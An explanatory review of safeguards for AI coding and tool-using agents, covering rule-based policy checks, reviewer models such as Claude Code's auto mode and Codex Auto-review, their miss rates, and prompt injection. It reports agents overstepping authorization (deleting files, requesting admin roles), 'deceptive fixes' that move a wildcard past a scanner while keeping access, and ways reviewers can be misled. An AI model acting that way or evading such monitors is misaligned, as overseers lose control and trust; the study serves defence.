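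Code cannot test every condition. If a user asks an agent to email Alice a summary of `notes.md`, no simple comparison can show whether the email is a faithful summary. In such cases, a Sapien rule can ask a model a yes/no question. The model sees only the notes and the proposed email, not the rest of the agent's history, and answers whether the email summarizes the notes.

Sapien combines the model's answer with the coded conditions using "and", so it allows the email only if the agent has read the notes, the recipient is Alice and the model answers yes. If somebody tricks the model into answering yes, the coded conditions still prevent the agent from sending the email to anyone else or sending a second one. The question can therefore only tighten a policy, but it can cause false blocks. In one test, the user asked to update a rent "standing order" that the bank's records listed as a one-time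 payment, and the model's answer blocked the correct update.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four recent models. On the 97 short tasks in AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer tasks than without a policy. On Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks, the success rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed within 4% of the rate without a policy. To test security, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent and every yes/no question returns yes. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal.

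| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of allowed tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

A list of allowed tools does so badly on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. More than four-fifths of the attacks that got past Sapien on each benchmark depended on meaning. In most of them, the harm was in the text of a file or message that the agent was allowed to write. Over half the remaining failures on AgentDojo only needed the agent to read an address the policy had left open, so they were not attacks on data.

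Writing a policy is slow, taking 148 seconds on average on Toolathlon. The mean task there took 679 seconds with a policy and 548 without. The coded checks took less than a millisecond. On the longer tasks, agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to an allowed one, mostly because the policy had blocked the single action the task required.

None of these tests involved a coding agent with free use of a shell, and the researchers switched off Toolathlon's Python tool for every agent beforehand. The approach is weakest with broad tools like these, which coding agents use for most of their work. The arguments of a call like `send_money(recipient, amount)` show what it will do, but that isn't true of a call to a tool that runs any Python program.

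*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records which files the command reads and writes, and holds back its network traffic. If the rules permit these effects, Tether lets them take effect; otherwise it discards the copy. It also tracks where sensitive data has gone. For example, an agent may upload a harmless status report, but if it then copies a confidential inventory into that file, Tether blocks an identical upload command.

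Tether's evaluation used coding agents. With one policy for all tasks, Tether blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. It stopped every attack in scope, but the scope included only attacks that break a rule about files, privileges or data flow. An agent can commit the wrong backup setting without breaking any such rule.

### Whether rules cost task success

Blocking an agent's actions doesn't always reduce the amount of work it finishes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a setting in which blocking actions helped agents finish. Those agents were general tool users that handled requests from airline customers and did not write code.

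The benchmark, τ²-bench, gives the agent a written airline policy and tools for changing bookings. The tools accept any well-formed request, so if the agent tries to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the tool cancels it and reports no error. The researchers found that in 78% of the agent's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

The four added checks are small Python functions that read the proposed call and the current database before anything changes. One tests whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, another tests baggage charges, a third stops changes to the number of passengers, and the last requires the agent to read a record before writing to it. When a call fails a check, the check blocks it and returns the reason to the agent. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, as it does by default in Claude Code when a hook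 breaks.

With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the agent made five attempts at each of 50 tasks. The number of successful attempts rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A second experiment with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%.

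Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five points, which could be chance. This is what one would expect if the blocks caused the gain, because a forbidden cancellation ruined the task for good without the checks, but the agent could still try something else after a block.

A rule can succeed where instructions fail. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without the check handled this correctly in at most one of 16 attempts, and agents with it did so in all 16. The check reads the booking from the database, so the customer's false information doesn't affect the result.

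The four checks differed greatly in quality. The researchers audited five candidate checks, including these four, by comparing each blocked call with the correct solution to the task.

| Check | Blocks | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

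The baggage check was deterministic and fast, but it was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Anyone who looked only at the overall gain would have kept it. Removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate, while removing any one of the other four checks raised it slightly. Any team can run the same audit by saving what each rule blocks, having people label a sample, and fixing or dropping the rules that are mostly wrong.

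The gain from adding checks depends on the tools accepting forbidden requests. In the benchmark's retail version, many tools already reject them, and successful attempts fell from 40 of 64 to 37 when checks were added, a difference within the range of chance. This is a reason to put rules for coding agents in the tools themselves where possible, as Grigorev did with deletion protection. Terraform and cloud providers' interfaces are more like the airline tools than the retail ones, because they carry out almost any valid request from an account with sufficient permissions. A similar benefit is therefore plausible for agents that manage infrastructure, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this.

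The researchers wrote the checks from the airline's policy and tested them on one set of tasks, with none held out. They did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, and part of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies each block. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain nearly reached zero. Agents also do not always recover from a block. On one task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five attempts.

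Palumbo and colleagues used the same benchmark with stronger models and a much fuller translation of its policies. With the rules, average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. These results and the AgentDojo results, where rules lowered task completion by more than twenty points, suggest that a rule helps when it forbids an action that would have spoiled the task anyway. A broad precaution reduces how much work gets completed, but may still be worth it.

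### Satisfying the letter of a rule

A policy's author can encode only some of what a team wants. An agent whose change is denied has a reason to look for any edit that removes the denial, and that edit may leave the original problem in place.

Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, studied this with security repairs to Terraform files. They used 96 modules, or reusable sets of Terraform files: 28 in which the researchers had planted a single defect, and 68 from public projects. For each module, they gave a model the file and one finding from the scanner Checkov, and asked for a minimal patch. The prompt included the text of the finding but not the security purpose behind it. The researchers then put each repaired file through a series of checks.

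| Check after the repair | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targeted finding is gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkov reports no findings at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| `validate` passes | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Terraform produces a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |

With the Gemini model, 83.3% of repairs cleared the targeted finding, but only 39.6% produced a working plan. A team that accepted every repair that cleared the finding would accept more than twice as many as a team that also required a working plan.

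Plans worked for 85.7% of the modules with planted defects and 20.6% of the public ones. The lower figure does not mean that the model broke most of the public files. Many of them depended on outside components that the test environment could not load, so they could not have produced a plan before the repair either. When the researchers supplied some of the missing components, the number of public modules that reached the next stage rose from 14 to 45. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026. The gap still shows that a file can clear its warning and be unusable, so a team has to check both that the warning is gone and that the file works.

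The researchers manually examined the Gemini repairs for which they could compare plans. All 23 repairs of planted defects were sound. Of the first 14 repairs to public modules, they judged that 10 had removed the warning but left the weakness, and they call these "deceptive fixes". In nine of the ten, a policy used a wildcard (an asterisk) to give an account access to every resource. The model rearranged the policy so that the wildcard was no longer where the scanner looked, but the access remained.

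The word "deceptive" describes the result of a fix, and the study had no evidence about whether the models were trying to evade the scanner. The rate of 10 in 14 is unreliable because nine of the ten cases involve a single Checkov rule, and the researchers found no deceptive fixes among the 31 repairs they examined in the run that supplied the missing pieces. The cases show that an agent can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose, but they are too few and too similar to show how often that happens.

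Alsaid and colleagues recommend comparing Terraform's plans from before and after a repair. The plans describe what the infrastructure will do, so moving text around in a file doesn't affect the comparison. The plan for a sound repair to a storage resource showed access changing from public to private, while the plan for one of the deceptive repairs showed no change to the resources that the policy covered. If a repair is meant to narrow access but changes nothing in the plan, it has not worked.

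A team can turn part of that comparison into another rule. The researchers wrote a short filter that reads the plan's list of changes, opens each access policy and counts the statements that still apply to every resource. If the count is above zero, a person must review the repair. The filter caught nine of the ten deceptive fixes and missed one in which a placeholder password remained accessible. The researchers designed the filter around those nine cases, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The filter would also flag some legitimate policies, because Amazon accepts only a wildcard for certain permissions.

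One proposed rule flags any repair after which the scanner reports more findings than before. It would have flagged 9 of the 10 deceptive fixes, but also 10 of the 23 sound repairs to planted defects, so it might work better as a warning than as a reason to block the change.

The researchers call plan comparison "necessary but not sufficient". For changes to access, they also want a policy simulator, a program that works out what an account could do before and after the change. They also want a human to review any repair that touches highly privileged resources, even when every automated check has passed.

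## Second models that approve or block single actions

A written rule can detect a wildcard in an access policy, but not whether anyone asked for that much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent proposed a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The role was real and the command was valid, but a second model blocked the command because the role went far beyond the request.

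Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both offer a second model that approves or blocks individual actions before they run. It does the reviewing that people used to do by answering permission prompts.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission before every command can produce hundreds of prompts in a session, and people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that they read the plans more closely.

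Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of employees had told Codex to allow every command that starts with `python`, which permits almost anything.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. The habit was more common among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people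 have little reason to exaggerate this habit.

Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

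In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said this happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

### Three tiers in Claude Code

Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers.

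1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with commands that the user's own rules permit. It suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
2. It also allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project directory, since version control records those edits and people can review them later.
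3. It sends everything else to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The imaginary company's backup edit falls into the second tier, so Claude Code would let the agent change 30 to 1 without consulting the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which describes the product as of late 2026, the agent may also push its work and open a pull request by default. The classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved. So auto mode would let this mistake through as far as the merge gate.

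The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't block the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model receives the same input with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and its second verdict decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the model reasons only about the few that look suspicious. Reusing nearly all the processing of the shared input also reduces the computation needed for the second stage.

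At launch the prompt contained more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Another instruction in the prompt is to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who writes "cancel my job" has not authorized the agent to pick the job with the most similar name and cancel it.

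Anthropic calls this kind of action overeager. The agent understands the goal and tries to help, but does more than the user would approve. Users rarely list what is off limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so both the agent and the classifier have to infer it.

### What the classifier reads

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool outputs.

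The agent's prose could mislead the classifier. To finish a task, an agent may claim that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly agreed to it. Tool outputs carry the risk of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. The classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, so it can't follow instructions planted in them. A separate scanner checks tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look hostile.

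In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool outputs. When it received only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because the classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, it can't always determine where an agent got a detail. If an agent proposes to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that number, the agent may have found it in a search or made it up. The same limit applies to the DataTalks.Club deletion. Auto mode now blocks `terraform destroy` by default, so it would probably have stopped that command, but only because of the type of command. The state file listed the production platform, and the classifier would not have received that information.

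By late 2026, Anthropic had also started giving the classifier the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, where teams write standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs `git status` and passes the result to the classifier. The default classifier model is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, although in many sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review as part of the agent's own model requests.

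### What a denial does

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At launch, an unattended run ended at that point. In the current version, such a run continues without the blocked action.

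If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, unlike when a hook script crashes.

Users can clear most blocks by saying specifically what they want. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the shared branch whose history would be overwritten. One approval normally covers one action, and a general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't count as approval. For a few rules, including the one against sending private data outside the organization, no user message will clear the block, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

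Instructions in the conversation can also make the classifier stricter. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, even if the agent decides it is now time to push. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was this kind of instruction. The classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation each time, but Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space. If that removes the message, the classifier no longer enforces the ban. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

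A block that the user can clear also depends on the user's judgment. The classifier would not have received the argument that persuaded Grigorev to allow `terraform destroy`, but he could still have cleared its block.

### False blocks and misses

Anthropic measured the two stages on three sets of actions.

| Measurement | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
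| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage blocked, so it can remove blocks but not add them. It removes most of the false blocks and some of the correct ones.

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure here and the least certain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set when it tuned the first stage and chose the classifier's inputs, so a fresh set could give a worse result.

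In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for later, similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current requirement to name the specific danger addresses the same weakness, but the evaluations that Anthropic published in August did not repeat the test on real overeager actions.

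Suppose that dangerous actions are rare, say 10 in 10,000, and that the measured rates apply.

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Good actions blocked | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9 | 1 | 849 | 99% |
| Both stages | 8 | 2 | 40 | 83% |

The second stage prevents about 800 false blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Five in six of the remaining blocks are still mistakes.

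Developers might not tolerate that many mistakes if they had to handle each one, but a false block usually means only one more attempt for the agent, which reads the denial and tries another approach without interrupting anyone. This matters most in long sessions. With a false-block rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session of 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. If each one ended the session, developers couldn't rely on an agent to run overnight. Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to pass, which is one reason for the limit of three consecutive blocks.

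The arithmetic also affects how to interpret customers' reports. In *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be true, but a classifier that blocked only good actions could produce the same figure. Gusto would have to label a sample of the denials to find out whether they were correct.

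### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files the agent can write and cuts off the network. The agent must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. When Auto-review is on, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. It does not review actions the sandbox already permits.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

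- 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 needed approval, and the reviewer allowed 713 of them.
- The reviewer denied 7. In 4 of these cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped to ask the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of 3. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, only 0.07% of the 10,000 actions would have been wrongly blocked. The sandbox makes these low numbers possible by preventing a lot of harm without judging intentions.

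The two reviewers also receive different inputs. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Auto-review's input typically includes the agent's visible messages and the outputs of its tools. Auto-review can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does, so it could look up who owns job `abc123`. However, its input may include text written by an attacker. Neither product shows its reviewer the agent's hidden reasoning.

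Denials work much as they do in Claude Code. Codex gives the agent the reason, tells it not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, and interrupts it after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17%, but its cases came from real sessions, so the figures do not show that Auto-review is better. Auto mode's miss rate was also much lower than 17% on synthetic cases of another kind. To assess usability, Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the reviewer agreed to requests that users had approved, and found that it did so 99.1% of the time. Given how people approve prompts, some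 of the remaining 0.9% may have been actions that the user should have refused.

Trębacz and colleagues do not regard Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and their testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. They also warn against relying on it to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. Ordinary mistakes there go unreviewed too. If the project folder is writable, Codex could make the backup edit without asking for approval.

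OpenAI (2026) uses Auto-review internally alongside fixed rules for known commands and a list of permitted network destinations, so the reviewing model handles only actions that the rules and list don't settle.

The April figures describe the original release and may not hold for the current one. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* that a release on 5 August changed how models with strong hacking skills interact with the approval system. The reviewer has also changed. In April it was GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, while a Codex version that outside researchers tested in November used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

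### People and the classifier on the same commands

Before making auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people do the same job. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

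The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a typical tester after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. As testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

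The gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the study probably understates what a careful engineer would catch. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the classifier's main weakness is with actions that look like something the user asked for. The person who made the request might judge those actions better than the classifier. The study also measured only misses, so it doesn't show how many good commands the testers or the classifier would have blocked.

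### Flagged sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who allow the company to analyse it. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. An unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

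These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Some may have chosen manual approval because they were working on something dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for harmless reasons, a smaller share of those sessions would be harmful even if auto mode were no safer. The result agrees with the tester study but adds less evidence than it seems to.

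Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and how to treat sensitive data. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

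The improvement on unseen attacks is more convincing than the combined figure, which includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic did not report whether the stricter classifier also blocked more good actions. It reasonably notes that the 7% miss rate is for attacks designed to succeed and should not be applied to ordinary use.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with Claude Code's permission checks off, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time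 Anthropic published these results.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these evaluations, and it sells the product that they favour.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers have mostly tested ambiguous requests, where auto mode is weakest. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such test, run in April. The tasks included cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches, but left unclear which ones the user meant. The classifier approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user meant, and many other actions that changed something never reached it.

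In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks in November to test recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each task came with a list of the objects the agent was allowed to change. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the list and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code.

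These figures are far worse than the vendors' own, partly because the tasks are deliberately difficult. The samples are also small. Claude Code's agent went too far only 24 times, and its classifier approved 13 of those actions, so the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Still, the tasks closely resemble Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should stop, such as the vague request to cancel a job.

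The reviewers also often lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The list allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. Of the 143 actions across the three products that exceeded what was allowed, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to the reviewers.

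| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas tuning a classifier usually lowers one and raises the other. Switching to a stronger reviewing model did not reliably reduce misses on the original requests. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, so a sentence written by a developer would probably help less.

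Claude Code's figure is 67% in the table but 54% in the live test, although both used the same 24 actions. The classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the actions in three rounds of identical requests, whereas a policy check would have given the same results each time.

Some misses remained even when the limits were stated. When the agent cancelled a job by its number, the reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code could not tell whose job it was, because they don't receive tool outputs. In a separate test across ten model settings, adding those outputs cut the miss rate for job cancellations from 60% to 4%. On these tasks, removing tool outputs weakens review more than Anthropic's tests suggested, though the researchers did not test outputs containing hostile text.

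Codex had a different problem, which was that its reviewer approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorized. The reviewer rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. A team that wants its limits enforced regardless of risk would have to say so in the reviewer's policy.

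The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action that broke the limits. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. In the backup example, the developer could have written "change staging only, and leave every production setting as it is". Adding such a sentence takes a few seconds, and it works even for edits that no classifier reviews.

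### Effects hidden behind a command

Clear limits don't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes the `build` folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

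Their system, Caper, runs the command first, in a container with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and where it tried to connect. A reviewing model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Tether, described earlier, also runs commands provisionally but judges the effects with fixed rules.

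The researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that uses the same command. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Auto mode was one of the six, but it ran with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships.

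Caper can undo only what happens inside its container, so it can't try `terraform apply` on a live database and then undo it. For infrastructure, the nearest equivalent is to give the reviewer Terraform's plan.

In the post announcing auto mode as the default, Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most tasks but switches it off and checks each call by hand when a session involves Terraform or Amazon's cloud.

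## Second models that review a finished change

The imaginary company's backup edit would get past auto mode and reach the merge gate. There, a reviewing model has to decide whether the finished change does what the user wanted, which is harder than deciding whether the user authorized a single action.

### What the reviewer gets and returns

The reviewing model gets at least the request and the diff. Many teams add the test output, and some let the model search and read the rest of the repository. In the backup example, the diff appears to match the request, and only the rest of the repository shows that the edit also affects production. A reviewer without access to the rest of the repository would have little reason to object.

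The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Models should verify each other* describe a routine in which Claude and Codex review each other's changes. A script saves a copy of the diff and gives it to the reviewer with an instruction stating the acceptance criteria. The reviewer can also read the current files but can't edit them. The saved diff records which change the reviewer judged, even if somebody edits the files later.

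The reviewer returns a numbered list of findings, each with a location, a required action and a severity. In the slides' example, an agent has tried to stop a cache, a store of saved results, from leaking data between customers. The reviewer reports that users from two different customers still share an entry if they have the same ID number, and marks this as a blocker. It also reports that no test covers this case. The agent has to answer every finding once, and it can dispute one if it has evidence. Here it fixes the blocker and disputes the second finding by pointing to an existing test that fails on the old code. The reviewer checks that test in the next round. If the two still disagree about a blocker after a fixed number of rounds, a person decides.

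The slides advise against showing the reviewer the agent's own diagnosis, because it could steer the reviewer towards the same conclusion. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests of its classifier support withholding the agent's messages. But *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a randomized test on patches from 21 coding agents in which adding the agent's final message did not make reviewing models accept more failed patches. That result may not apply to a full diagnosis, which is longer than a closing message, so withholding the diagnosis is still an easy precaution.

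### Google's filter for bug fixes

At Google, an agent tries to fix reported bugs, and developers review the patches it produces. Most of those patches don't work, so developers waste time reading them. In *Abstain and Validate* (2026), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues tested two filters. Abstention skips bugs the agent is unlikely to fix, and validation discards patches that are unlikely to be correct.

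Validation has four steps:

1. Google's build system compiles the patched code and runs the tests that depend directly on the edited files. The filter discards any patch that fails.
2. The filter also discards a patch if the last test command that the agent ran had failed.
3. A model reads the bug report and the original contents of the files that the patch edited. It then writes a "fix specification", usually a diagnosis and a list of properties that a correct fix should have. It sees neither the agent's patch nor any known fix.
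4. A second model call reads the bug report, the patch, the results of the agent's tests and the specification. It returns a yes/no verdict, an explanation and a confidence score.

The confidence score is zero if the verdict is no. If the verdict is yes, the score comes from the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that the model gave to the *n* tokens, or pieces of text, in its response:

score = exp((ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

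This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities. It measures how likely the model was to produce that wording, not how likely the patch is to work. Cambronero and colleagues therefore used it only to rank the patches that had passed the tests, keeping either the top quarter or the top tenth.

The main experiment used 174 bugs that people had reported. The agent made 20 attempts at each one, with up to 25 steps per attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the agent and the validation. Every bug had a test that the original code failed and the developers' real fix passed. The researchers hid this test from both the agent and the reviewer, and counted a patch as successful if it passed the test.

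The researchers scored each filter by calculating the share of successful patches among those it kept for each bug, then averaging those shares across bugs. For example, if 4 of a bug's 20 patches work and the filter keeps 5 patches, including 2 that work, the bug's score rises from 20% to 40%. The average leaves out bugs with no patches left, so a filter can also raise its score by rejecting every patch for hard bugs.

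| Filter on patches | Success without abstention | Success with abstention | Bugs left with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.21 | 39 |
| Regression tests only | 0.14 | not reported | not reported |
| Validation, yes/no verdict | 0.16 | 0.29 | 33 |
| Validation, top quarter by score | 0.21 | 0.35 | 25 |
| Validation, top tenth by score | 0.29 | 0.53 | 12 |

Validation alone raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.29, but the model's yes/no verdict accounted for little of that gain. Among patches that had passed the regression tests, the verdict let through 42% of the bad ones and blocked 24% of the good ones. Most of the gain came from showing developers only the top-ranked tenth of patches, which also discarded many good ones. On average across bugs, a good patch had a 54% chance of reaching a developer under the yes/no verdict and a 16% chance when only the top tenth were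 shown.

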